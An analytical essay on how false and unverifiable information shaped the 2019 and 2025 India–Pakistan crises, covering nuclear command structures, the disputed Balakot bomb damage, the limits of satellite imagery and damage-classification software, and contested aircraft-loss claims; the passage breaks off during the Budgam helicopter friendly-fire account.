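# Unreliable information and strikes near nuclear command sites in the India–Pakistan crises of 2019 and 2025

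## The two crises and the nuclear commands of India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since they became independent in 1947. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and each had about 170 warheads by 2025, according to Kimball and Liang's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (2025). In February 2019 and May 2025, India struck Pakistani territory from the air after a militant attack in Kashmir, Pakistan retaliated, and the fighting stopped within days amid American pressure. Christopher Clary notes in *Four Days in May* (2025), a Stimson Center working paper, that no other nuclear-armed states had used air power on each other's soil. In both crises, leaders had to make decisions while much of what they and their publics heard was false, disputed or impossible to check.

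### February 2019: Pulwama and Balakot

On 14 February 2019 a suicide attacker killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in a convoy in the Pulwama district of Indian-administered Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Over the following days the two armies exchanged heavy artillery fire across the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir.

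On 26 February Indian jets bombed an alleged Jaish camp near the Pakistani town of Balakot. It was India's first strike on Pakistan outside Kashmir since the 1971 war. The two governments still disagree about what the bombs hit. On 27 February Pakistani aircraft struck in Indian-administered Kashmir. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. Each side then reportedly threatened the other with missiles. Pakistan announced on 28 February that it would free the pilot and handed him over on 1 March.

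Wrong guesses about intent contributed to the crisis. In 2016, after militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri, India raided across the Line of Control and Pakistan denied that anything had happened. In *The Pulwama Crisis*, Yusuf (2019) argues that India and the United States expected Pakistan to show the same restraint after the Balakot strike, whereas Pakistani leaders feared that doing so would teach India it could strike without retaliation. Pakistan also misread Washington. A bureaucratic delay held up a call Pakistan had requested between its foreign minister and the American secretary of state, and some in Pakistan wondered whether the Americans were giving India time to act. Moeed Yusuf later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, so his account of Pakistani thinking is well informed but not impartial.

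### April and May 2025: from Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, another militant group based in Pakistan, but Pakistan denied involvement. Most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's record of backing militants, although India had published little evidence. On 23 April India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

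Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, five in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. It did not strike Pakistani military targets. Within hours, Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two sides have never agreed on how many.

India reported Pakistani drone attacks on fifteen places during the night of 7–8 May, and videos show its air defences firing, but Pakistan's military spokesmen denied any such attack until the last night of the fighting. India retaliated on the morning of 8 May with drones aimed at air-defence radars, one of them in Lahore, and there was a similar exchange the following night. On the evening of 9 May, Indian time, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, called Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a "dramatic escalation", which came within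 hours.

The times below are Indian (Pakistan is half an hour behind) and come from the Stimson Center chronology.

| 10 May 2025 | Event | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| From 01:40 | Pakistan fires missiles at Indian airbases | Indian briefing; Pakistan later confirmed using two types of short-range ballistic missile that night or earlier |
| About 02:15 | Pakistan's military spokesman alleges that India has fired six missiles that landed on Indian soil | His word alone |
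| About 03:00 | India hits Nur Khan airbase near Rawalpindi, one of at least eleven sites it attacks that night | Indian statements; commercial satellite images for most of the airbases |
| 08:00 | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that oversees nuclear use | Pakistan's military |
| 09:15 | Pakistan's director-general of military operations tries the hotline to his Indian counterpart and gets no answer | Timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament |
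| By 11:00 | Pakistan's defence minister declares that nobody has scheduled such a meeting | The minister |
| 13:15 and 15:30 | The two officers speak twice and agree to cease fire | The same Indian timeline |
| 17:25 | President Donald Trump announces the ceasefire | His own post |

Fewer than 200 people appear to have died in the four days, more than 50 of them near the Line of Control. Clary doubts that either side could have been sure by the end "whose turn it was". The decisive calls took place before anyone could have finished assessing the damage, so he also infers that Pakistan's leaders knew little about what their own missiles and drones had hit when they accepted the idea of a ceasefire.

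### Who would decide on nuclear use

In Pakistan, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the National Command Authority (NCA), a body of ministers and senior officers under the prime minister. The Strategic Plans Division (SPD), a military-run organisation in Rawalpindi, carries out the NCA's work. According to Feroz Hassan Khan, a former SPD director cited in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the division plans operations, oversees the development and storage of the weapons, controls every movement of the nuclear forces and transmits the NCA's orders. Khan calls the nuclear domain the division's "exclusive purview". The officers who run the arsenal are therefore also the ones who would tell the prime minister what was happening to it.

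Convening the NCA can also be a signal, though interpretations differ. During the 2019 crisis, the army's spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the NCA means." Kristensen and colleagues interpret this as a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Yusuf describes the meeting as the only exception in a crisis "notably devoid" of nuclear signalling.

Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, then head of the SPD, said it might do so if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy, or caused serious internal upheaval. These conditions are matters of degree. Pakistan would have to judge, for example, how much of its air force counts as a large part and how much India had already destroyed, so a bad damage estimate could directly affect a nuclear decision.

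The Week summarises India's doctrine as a minimum deterrent, no first use, and massive retaliation against a nuclear attack. India's Nuclear Command Authority (NCA) has two tiers, which the government described in January 2003. Only the Political Council, under the prime minister, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, under the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its directives. A separate Strategic Forces Command manages the nuclear forces.

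### Pakistan's 27th amendment

During both crises, the chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a four-star officer separate from the army chief, oversaw nuclear policy. The 27th constitutional amendment, passed in November 2025, abolished the chairman's office. Under the new Article 243, the army chief is also Chief of the Defense Forces (CDF), and the prime minister appoints a Commander of the National Strategic Command from the army on the CDF's recommendation (Gazette of Pakistan, *Twenty seventh Amendment Act, 2025*, 2025). The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (National Assembly of Pakistan, 2025) sets the commander's term at three years, lets the prime minister extend it, and bars courts from hearing challenges to the appointment.

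The Express Tribune reported that Field Marshal Asim Munir, who had led the army through the May 2025 fighting, became the first CDF on 4 December 2025, and that General Aamer Raza became the first strategic commander in July 2026. Parliament completed the change in August 2026. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* gave the CDF the NCA seat once held by the chairman, whose post had been abolished, and added the strategic commander as a member. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* made the CDF operational commander of the armed forces and the prime minister's principal military adviser.

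It is disputed how much authority this leaves the prime minister. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes Munir as taking "full command" of the SPD, although Article 243 does not mention the division. StratNews Global, an Indian outlet, cites a Pakistani newspaper report that the body under the prime minister keeps the final say on nuclear use, but also repeats a rumour that its role will be merely informational. A sympathetic analysis in South Asian Voices welcomes the single chain of command because rivalry between offices could itself cause unwanted escalation. The point about speed and coordination is fair, but the officer who would be fighting the conventional war now also advises the prime minister on it and picks the general who runs the nuclear forces. If army headquarters misreads an attack, fewer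 people of equal standing can object.

### The recessed posture

Outside analysts believe that both countries store their warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, which is called a recessed posture. Samar Mubarik Mund, who once directed Pakistan's National Defense Complex, said in 2013 that a Pakistani warhead is itself kept in three or four parts at as many locations until the "eleventh hour". Before any launch, crews would have to collect the parts, assemble the weapon, join it to a missile or aircraft and move it into position. This takes time, and satellites or intercepted calls may reveal the movement of people and vehicles. The process therefore gives the adversary some notice, outsiders a chance to intervene, and leaders who have reacted to a false alarm time to stop.

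Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, find no public evidence that Pakistan began readying its nuclear weapons in any of the five crises they examine, though this does not prove that it did not. American officials cited "alarming intelligence" before Vance's call on 9 May, but nobody has disclosed what it was. It may have concerned nuclear readiness, which Clary notes Pakistan can change without announcing a meeting of the NCA. Kidwai spoke in 2024 of an "operationally ready nuclear capability", which is hard to reconcile with storing weapons disassembled. The same practice would not suit India's missile submarines, because a submarine on patrol must carry any weapons it may have to fire.

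Another weakness of the buffer is that moving weapons out of a base for fear of losing them looks, from outside, much like preparing to use them.

### From sensor to decision

Warning means detecting that an attack is being prepared or is under way, and identifying its type. Assessment means judging what has happened, who did it, what it damaged and what the other side intends. For example, Indian air defences seem to have intercepted an object near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border, just after midnight on 10 May 2025. Telling the crews that a missile was coming was warning, while identifying it from the wreckage as a Pakistani Fatah-II, as Indian newspapers reported, and judging whether Pakistan now meant to widen the war were assessment.

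Neither government publishes its own procedure in detail, but any such system has to get through roughly these steps:

1. A sensor records something: a radar echo, a satellite image, an intercepted call, a bystander's video.
2. An operator or a program decides whether it is a real event or noise.
3. Someone classifies it as, say, a drone, a fighter, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile.
4. Analysts match it with other sensors and reports to find its origin, course and likely target.
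5. They judge who is responsible, what damage it did and what the other side wants.
6. Staff condense all this into a summary and send it up.
7. Commanders put options, and usually a recommendation, to the leader.
8. The leader decides, or waits.

Officials may have only minutes to assess a missile in flight and decide how to respond, while assessing a bombed building can take weeks. In either case, an early mistake tends to lose its caveats as officials pass it up the chain of command, so an operator's "probably a missile" may reach the prime minister as "a missile". "Automated analysis" means software that does any of the work between the raw reading and the decision: classifying images or radar tracks, combining sensor data, summarising reports or recommending actions. The term excludes radar that only displays an echo.

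### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The usual terms for how conflicts escalate come from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan and colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage or send a message, as India did in 2019 when it chose to bomb beyond Kashmir. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not realise that the other side will see the act as crossing a line. It is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a crew hits the wrong target. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan after what India called a technical malfunction, but Pakistan did not retaliate and the accident did not become an escalation.

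False information contributes most to inadvertent escalation. India presented its drone strikes of 8 May 2025 as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who had heard their own military deny sending any drones saw the strikes as new aggression, and even those who doubted the denial may not have thought that targeting Karachi and Lahore was equivalent to targeting small Indian cities. In the Stimson Center paper, Clary reaches a milder overall conclusion that each side sometimes surprised the other, but neither escalated several steps further than it had intended.

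### Who is speaking

Much of the record comes from people with a stake in it. Mike Pompeo, who helped to defuse the 2019 crisis as American secretary of state, wrote in a 2023 memoir that India and Pakistan had come "close" to a "nuclear conflagration". Yusuf, who was soon to join the Pakistani government, wrote in the spring of 2019 that he thought the nuclear risk was "extremely low".

The anonymous briefings on the 2025 crisis disagree about the order of events. Officials who spoke to CNN said Washington became alarmed before the heavy strikes of 10 May, but in the *New York Times* account the strikes, including the one on Nur Khan, caused the alarm. The governments also contradict each other about the ceasefire. India says Pakistan's director-general of military operations asked for it. Kimball and Liang record that Pakistan's military spokesman told a press conference on 11 May that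 the Indians had asked first. Trump credited American mediation, which India denies.

Satellite images, debris, the time stamps on public statements and occasionally paperwork can settle some of these disputes. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's air force and military engineers advertised contracts for repairs at several bases, including Nur Khan, and Kristensen and colleagues use the list as evidence of where India had done damage. Private threats and motives seldom leave such evidence. The sources on Pakistan's nuclear forces are even weaker, since most details come from retired officials speaking for themselves, Indian officials often have political reasons for what they say, and news media in both countries exaggerate. Careful reference works also contain errors. Kristensen and colleagues write in the same survey that Pakistan returned the captured pilot "a week later", but it returned him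 after two days.

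## Assessing bomb damage at Balakot

On 26 February 2019, India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, said that the air force had struck Jaish-e-Mohammed's biggest training camp and killed "a very large number" of militants. The same morning, Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, posted photographs of broken trees and bomb fragments and wrote that the Indian aircraft had dropped their payload in the open as they fled. Both men were describing Jaba Top, a wooded ridge about ten kilometres south of Balakot where Jaish ran a religious school.

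Gokhale gave no figure for the dead, but anonymous officials told reporters that day that about 300 militants had died. Firstpost (2019) records figures of 350 from government sources, 250 from ruling party president Amit Shah, and about 400 from the agriculture minister. These claims came before a general election due by May. Air force officers were more careful. One said on 28 February that it was too early to estimate damage or casualties, and the air chief, B.S. Dhanoa, said that his service did not count the dead. Air Marshal C. Harikumar, who headed Western Air Command during the strike, conceded a year later in The Week's *Hit and run* (2020) that there was "no precise body count".

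The figure of 300 may have begun as an estimate of how many people were in the camp. According to *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (Agarkhedkar, 2019), an article sympathetic to the air force, Indian intelligence had detected about 300 active mobile connections there in the days before the strike. If the figure came from that count, someone between the agencies and the press reported the number of phones as the number of deaths.

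### Craters in the woods

Outside analysts located the impacts within days. *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?*, by DFRLab, a group that investigates conflicts using public evidence, matched Ghafoor's photographs to the ridge and compared satellite images from 25 and 27 February. The only change between them was in the woods, roughly 100 metres from the nearest building. The tail fins in the photographs resembled those of the SPICE 2000, an Israeli guidance kit that turns a 2,000-pound bomb into a glide bomb with a stated accuracy of about three metres. DFRLab thought it very unlikely that trees or low image resolution were hiding structural damage.

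*India's strike on Balakot*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, places the impacts among the trees on three separate grounds: journalists' photographs of craters matched to the terrain, disturbed ground in a sharper image from 27 February, and infrared satellite data showing three circles, each about 30 metres wide, where vegetation disappeared within two days either side of the strike. Indian officials told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that militants training with explosives could have made the craters. The infrared dates and the fins both count against that explanation.

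India says its aircraft released five bombs. ASPI located three impacts, and villagers showed Reuters reporters four craters, so the public evidence does not account for every bomb. One may have fallen unnoticed under the trees or hit a building.

ASPI noticed that all three precision bombs had missed in nearly the same direction, and suggested an error in the target's height as one possible cause. Satellite navigation measures height from an idealised model of the Earth, whereas many maps measure it from mean sea level, and in north-eastern Pakistan the two differ by around 33 metres. A bomb aimed 33 metres above a roof lands beyond it. On level ground the overshoot is 33 metres divided by the tangent of the dive angle, which comes to 33 metres at 45 degrees but only about 6 metres at 80 degrees. According to a rebuttal in ThePrint, an Indian news site, the tall trees required a dive of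 at least 80 degrees, and the bomb also steers by matching camera images. If that is right, the height error cannot explain a miss of 100 metres, but this would not change where the craters are.

### What a 72-centimetre image can show

The buildings were harder to judge than the woods. The first high-resolution pictures to become public, which the satellite company Planet Labs took on 4 March, showed details as small as 72 centimetres. At least six buildings were standing and the site looked almost the same as in April 2018, according to the Reuters report carried in Arab News' *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019). European Space Imaging's *Satellite Imagery confirms India missed target in Pakistan airstrike* (2019) then presented a sharper picture from 27 February, with details as small as 50 centimetres, and reported no scorching and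 "no large distinguishable holes" in the roofs. Williams (2019), in *Beyond Posturing and Rhetoric*, reached the same conclusion by comparing images from 6 March and 2017.

Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite images of weapons sites at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, told Reuters that he saw no evidence of bomb damage. He and his colleague Dave Schmerler added that weapons of the reported size would have caused obvious damage. Whether the damage would be obvious depends on the type of bomb. An ordinary 2,000-pound bomb carries about 430 kilograms of explosive and would wreck such a building, but a bomb that pierces the roof and explodes inside might leave only an entry hole visible to a satellite.

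Such a hole is close to the limit of what these images can record. The casing of a standard 2,000-pound bomb is about 46 centimetres wide. Indian accounts put the holes at anything from 50 centimetres to a metre. Taking the stated detail as the width of one pixel on the ground, a round hole would cover this many pixels:

| Width of hole | 72 cm image (Planet Labs) | 50 cm image (European Space Imaging) | 30 cm image |
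|---|---|---|---|
| 46 cm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 80 cm | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 m | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.7 |

A hole as wide as the bomb would darken one pixel of the Planet Labs image of 4 March by about a third, or several neighbouring pixels by less if it fell across their edges. Dirt, a shadow or image compression can have the same effect. The image is therefore good evidence that no building collapsed or burned, but almost no evidence about whether a roof had a hole that small. The 50-centimetre image is a better test, especially of India's later claim that a single roof had three holes, each a metre wide, but even there each hole would cover only three pixels.

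### Four marks on the wrong roof

On 6 March, NDTV's *Before And After Satellite Images Of Jaish-e-Mohammed Camp Show Possible Bomb Impact* (2019) responded to Lewis by reporting "four likely bomb entry points" on the roof of the largest building. Vinayak Bhat, a retired Indian colonel who had worked on satellite intelligence, had described the same marks in ThePrint. He suspected they were fresh metal sheets, painted over to cover holes. Bhat also wrote that a SPICE 2000 could blow such a tin-roofed building "to smithereens", so his explanation of the marks depended on the assumption that India had used a smaller bomb.

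A week later NDTV had seen an unpublished image of a different building, a hostel for trainees, with three holes in its roof, each a metre wide. In *What Unreleased Satellite Images Of The Balakot Strikes Show* (2019), NDTV was no longer sure that anything had hit the large hall. Air force sources then said that the hall had not been a target, and Harikumar later confirmed this. In ThePrint's *New Balakot images show 3 clear IAF Spice 2000 bomb holes*, Sameer Joshi, a former Indian Mirage pilot who defends the strike, compared pictures taken at different times of day. He decided that the marks on the hall might be permanent, and so identified bomb holes on a building that India had not attacked.

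The official count of buildings hit also changed. On 3 March, NDTV's *What Happened At Balakot?* (2019) said images were expected to show hits on five structures. Within days, officials were telling the *Indian Express* that the number was four, according to Swarajya's summary. In April, NDTV's *Why Air Force Has Not Shown Video Proof Of Balakot Strike* (2019) reported that an internal review had found hits on three of four targets, with three bombs hitting one target and one bomb hitting each of the other two.

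### The images India did not publish

India said its best evidence was synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) imagery, which aircraft or satellites can collect at night and through cloud. That mattered because cloud had obscured the site when an Indian satellite passed over on the morning of the strike. The air force gave the government a dossier of radar and other satellite images, and officials showed at least one picture to a few journalists. NDTV reported that a friendly country had supplied the clearest images under confidentiality terms.

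Descriptions of the unpublished material are inconsistent. The Quint's *Satellite Images vs Bunker Buster Ammo* (2019) repeats an official's statement that radar images showed the roofs missing on the first day and repaired after two days. European Space Imaging's picture, taken on the day in between, shows the roofs in place. In *Op Sindoor*, a later essay for an Indian air-power think tank, Bhat (2025) writes that the Pakistani army finished its clean-up before 10 a.m. on the day of the strike, which would explain the picture but contradicts the official. Missing roofs also differ from three small holes. In August 2025 Air Chief Marshal Amar Preet Singh said that no images of the damage had been available and that the claim of heavy losses rested on intelligence, according to NDTV's *Happy We Tackled Ghost Of Balakot* (2025). He may have meant images he could publish.

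Pakistan made the damage harder to check. Its army kept reporters out of the school for more than a month, then took eight journalists on a guided visit during which tarpaulins covered some areas. Pakistan had reason to hide a Jaish camp whether or not a bomb had hit it, so these restrictions do not prove a hit, although Indian commentators treat them as proof. Pakistani leaders also feared the precedent of leaving a strike unanswered, whatever it had hit, so Dhanoa's argument that Pakistan would not have retaliated for bombs in a forest is also unconvincing.

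Witness accounts also conflict. Reuters reporters visited the area twice in the first week, and local medical staff told them they had seen no casualties. Francesca Marino, a journalist with sources in the area, reported that witnesses had seen ambulances carry away up to 35 bodies. In a recording from a Jaish meeting, a speaker acknowledged that bombs had fallen on the group's centre but denied that anyone had died. The recording is weak evidence on either point, because a Jaish speaker could gain sympathy from an attack and lose face by admitting deaths.

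### Can a bomb kill everyone inside and leave the building standing?

The Indian reply has a sound basis in military history. After the Second World War, American surveyors compared aerial photographs with the damage on the ground and found that interpreters had struggled to assess the damage from bombs that exploded well below the roof. Agarkhedkar also describes a hangar at Syria's T-4 airbase that had lost a few panels on the outside but was almost completely destroyed inside after an Israeli strike in April 2018. But the weapon used there is unknown, and even that hangar had some damage visible from outside.

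Joshi gives the fullest technical case for Balakot. His air force sources told him that the bombs were a "penetrator" version with 70 to 80 kilograms of explosive in a heavy hardened case. A fuze inside counts the floors as the bomb breaks through them and sets it off at the chosen depth. Joshi estimates the pressure of an explosion in an enclosed space with the formula

Δp = 2410 × (m / V)^0.72

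where Δp is the rise in pressure in kilopascals, m the explosive in kilograms and V the volume of the space in cubic metres. He writes that about 14 kilopascals can bring down a light building and that 80 kilograms exploding at floor level would produce about 19. That is enough for a collapse, so he argues that the bombs first dug 3.5 metres into the rock, which weakened the blast.

Using the dimensions in his article, the formula gives about 94 kilopascals for the large hall (30 by 30 by 8 metres), not 19. For the hostel (12 by 10 by 8 metres), which India says three bombs hit, it gives about 400, nearly thirty times his threshold for collapse. The true figures would be lower because windows and a thin roof would let much of the pressure escape. Still, the explanation depends almost entirely on the bombs having buried themselves, and rock that shielded the walls would also have shielded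 the people. Air force officers gave NDTV a different account, saying that the pressure wave kills everyone "within a confined room".

ASPI judged that even a reduced charge would have caused damage visible in the 50-centimetre image. But officials showed NDTV a satellite picture of a test building in the Pokhran desert with a small hole where a SPICE 2000 had entered in 2016. The air force's review found that it could have matched weapon to target better, according to The Express Tribune's *IAF tacitly admits Balakot airstrike did not go according to plan*. In June 2019 India ordered more than 100 SPICE bombs with the ordinary high-explosive warhead, which ThePrint described as able to reduce buildings to rubble. The review and the order also suggest that India had used penetrators and regretted it, but none of this evidence shows where the five bombs landed.

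On the public evidence, at least three bombs probably fell in the woods. Bombs may have hit one or two small buildings, but no published evidence supports a death toll in the hundreds.

### Choosing targets that will look damaged

The Mirages had also carried Crystal Maze missiles, which send video back to the aircraft as they approach the target. The crews released none. NDTV's sources blamed low cloud, while Harikumar cited "procedural issues". The air force did not want to be without pictures again. In *Burden of Proof* (2025), Godbole, a serving wing commander, argues that the need for visible proof influenced India's choice of targets and weapons in May 2025. Godbole infers this from a senior officer's account of how planners cut a long list to nine sites. Bhat attributes the choice of sites to fresh intelligence that militants were present.

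If Godbole is right, the doubts about Balakot made the next strike more conspicuous, and conspicuous damage is harder for the other side to deny or ignore. Satellite images were still not always enough in 2025. Bhat judged that one building in Muridke, a Lashkar-e-Taiba site, had collapsed, but he found the changes in the images subtle "even to a trained eye", and photographs from the ground were needed to prove the collapse.

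### How software compares two images

Finding differences between pictures of the same place at different times is called change detection. Programs that apply it to damaged buildings usually work as follows:

1. They align the two images so that each roof falls on the same pixels in both.
2. They outline every building in the earlier image, before anything had collapsed.
3. A neural network converts each building's "before" and "after" pictures into numbers that describe edges, textures and shadows.
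4. The network compares the two sets of numbers and gives each damage class a score.
5. The program reports the class with the highest score.

Developers train the network by adjusting it until its output matches the labels people have given to thousands of buildings. Differences in season, sun angle or camera position also change the pixels, so the network must learn to ignore those changes.

Much of this research still uses xBD, a 2019 collection of satellite images taken before and after natural disasters, which sorts buildings into four classes: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. Researchers usually report an F1 score for each class. Precision (P) is the share of buildings a program puts in a class that belong there, recall (R) is the share of buildings belonging to the class that the program finds, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). For example, a program scores 50% for "destroyed"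 if half the buildings it labels destroyed are destroyed and it finds half of all the destroyed buildings.

The table combines results from two studies. The xBD row shows results for the unmodified baseline program in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026). *Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) compared five versions of a classifier, and its rows show the best score any version reached in each class.

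| F1 score (%) | No damage | Minor | Major | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBD, same collection as the training data | 95.2 | 57.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 |
| Best of five versions, disasters seen in training | 92.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 77.9 |
| Best of five versions, unseen disaster (Tuscaloosa) | 78.4 | 43.2 | 32.8 | 61.3 |

The programs recognise rubble and untouched roofs far better than intermediate damage, such as a hole in the roof of a standing building. Even the best version scored at most 43% on intermediate damage from a disaster it had not been trained on. Overall accuracy hides this weakness. In the data for *Damage-TriageFormer* (2026), a system that uses only the image taken after the disaster, about 74% of buildings were undamaged, so a program that labelled every building undamaged would be 74% accurate. The system's F1 score for partial roof damage was 47%.

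Other designs also perform worse in new places. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) found that the program with the best results on a standard test did poorly on disasters missing from its training data, probably because it had memorised features of particular places. The baseline and its improved versions in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework* also lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, which included floods in Pakistan. Damage from a strike on a Himalayan ridge would be even harder to assess, because most of the training examples come from natural disasters.

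The labels can be wrong. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini and Murphy, 2025) compared the labels people gave 15,814 buildings from satellite and drone images after three American hurricanes. The two sets differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20%. A program trained on satellite labels learns to miss the same damage, and those misses count as correct if it is also tested against satellite labels.

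Radar works through cloud but has other limitations. *BRIGHT* (2025) is a public dataset that pairs optical images from before an event with radar images from after it, at 0.3 to 1 metre per pixel. Radar images are taken at an angle, so tall objects hide or distort what is behind them, and the images have a grain called speckle. A metre-wide hole would be only one to three pixels across and could be hard to distinguish from the speckle. The 2026 competition described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) covered 14 events and seven types of disaster, including armed conflict, but every building had to be classified as intact, damaged or destroyed. A building with sound walls and a wrecked interior would probably be classified as intact.

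### What "no visible damage" is worth

An intact-looking roof is weaker evidence against a hit if the weapon often leaves roofs looking intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with even odds that a bomb hit the hostel, and that a roof that wasn't hit always looks intact. If an ordinary bomb leaves visible damage 95% of the time, seeing an intact roof lowers the chance of a hit to 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. If a penetrator leaves visible damage only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.70 / 1.70, or about 41%. The image and the program's answer are the same in both cases. The estimates differ because of what the analyst knows about the weapon, and India had not officially disclosed the weapon when Lewis gave his opinion.

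An accurate output would therefore state the limits of the observation along with the damage class. For the Planet Labs image of the hostel, it would report no visible structural change at a resolution of 72 centimetres and say that the image could not rule out holes up to about a metre wide. It would mark the condition of the interior as unknown and leave the number of dead blank. It would list the fresh impacts in the woods separately, because they are evidence of where the bombs landed even when the roof provides none.

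## Identifying aircraft and counting losses

Shoot-downs are harder to confirm than damage to buildings, which analysts can photograph again the next day. An aircraft that disappears from radar may have crashed, landed or flown home behind a ridge. Air forces therefore base a shoot-down claim on several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
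|---|---|---|
| Radar track | Something flew a certain path and then disappeared | The aircraft may have dropped behind a mountain, jammed the radar or turned across its beam |
| Missile data | A crew fired, and when the missile should have arrived | The target may have escaped, or two crews may claim the same aircraft |
| Wreckage | The type of aircraft, and sometimes its serial number | Different types share parts, and fragments may not reveal which weapon hit |
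| Pilots | Somebody ejected, landed or went to hospital | Witnesses may count one person twice |

An aircraft can hide from an airborne radar by turning across its beam. The radar distinguishes aircraft from the ground by their Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it moves towards or away from the radar. An aircraft crossing the beam at right angles has about the same shift as the ground below it, so the filter that removes ground echoes also removes the aircraft's echo.

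### The F-16 of February 2019

India says that Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman shot down a Pakistani F-16 from his MiG-21 before Pakistan captured him on 27 February 2019. On 8 April, Air Vice Marshal R.G.K. Kapoor presented what the air force called "irrefutable evidence". According to The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, he showed two partly redacted images from an airborne radar. The first showed several Pakistani jets and one Indian jet in combat, and in the second, one of the Pakistani tracks was missing. The War Zone's *Indian radar data that supposedly proves they downed an F-16* (2019) points out that two still images cannot show that the track never came back, or that it was an F-16.

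Kapoor's other evidence concerned the pilots. Indian army posts had reported parachutes coming down in different places. India said it had also intercepted Pakistani radio traffic about two captured pilots, one of them in a military hospital, but it released no recording or transcript. Pakistani spokesmen had at first announced a second prisoner. These three pieces of evidence may largely repeat one mistake. A mob attacked Varthaman before the Pakistani authorities detained him, gave him first aid, questioned him and moved him to a military hospital. Two units could each have reported a captured pilot, and their reports could have been the source of both the radio traffic and the spokesmen's statements. The MiG-21 also carries a drogue parachute, which may explain the report of an extra parachute.

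India displayed part of an AIM-120, an American missile that, in Pakistan's fleet, only the F-16 can carry. This is good evidence that F-16s took part in the battle, which Pakistan denied, but not that one crashed. Pakistan displayed missiles from the MiG-21's wreck to argue that Varthaman had never fired. One was missing its middle section, which holds the warhead. An explosion near a target would destroy that section, but the crash might have done so too.

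On 4 April *Foreign Policy* had reported, citing two unnamed American defence officials, that the United States had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. A complete count by serial number would be better evidence than anything Kapoor showed. However, the Pentagon reportedly said it knew of no such investigation, and the State Department refused to discuss its monitoring of exported weapons. *The War Zone* doubts a related story that Pakistan gathered all its roughly 76 F-16s at one base, because some are always under repair. Inspectors could have counted those under repair wherever they were, so this is a weaker objection to the count itself.

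Pakistan probably lost no F-16, and the anonymous count is not the only evidence. There are photographs of the MiG-21's crash site, but by April nobody had produced even an unconfirmed picture of a second wreck on either side of the Line of Control, and there was no sign that Pakistan was searching for a missing crew. Pakistan's claim to have shot down a second Indian jet also fails for lack of wreckage. Parts of the Indian press nonetheless now report India's F-16 claim as fact. Thakur, covering a court martial for The Tribune in 2023, wrote without qualification that Varthaman shot down an F-16.

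### An Indian missile hits an Indian helicopter

That court martial concerned another loss on the same morning. While the two air forces fought about 100 kilometres away, an Indian missile battery at Srinagar airbase shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter near Budgam. All six people on board and a civilian on the ground died.

The Pioneer's *CO sacked, IAF officers face jail for copter crash* reports that the operators saw a low, slow, unidentified target. Shukla (2019), in *India downing own helicopter*, explains that the operators had only a blip to go on because nobody can identify an aircraft by eye at the ranges of the missile they used. A source told ThePrint, for *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash*, that they took the target for an unmanned aircraft.

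The court martial found that the base's chief operations officer had assigned the target to the missile unit at 10:10, when it was 23 kilometres away. The missile hit at 10:14. Even if the target had flown all 23 kilometres in those four minutes, its average speed would have been about 345 kilometres an hour. It is therefore very unlikely that the target was a fighter flying straight at the base, but it could have been a drone or a helicopter. The missile's flight took about 12 seconds, which left most of the four minutes to ask the control tower, which was in contact with the helicopter.

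Several checks should have prevented the launch:

- The helicopter's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a transponder that sends a coded signal to friendly radars, was off. Air headquarters had ordered all aircraft in the region to keep it on, but ThePrint's sources said crews at Srinagar habitually switched it off because it interfered with civilian transmissions and could reveal them to the enemy.
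- The helicopter approached outside the corridor reserved for friendly aircraft.
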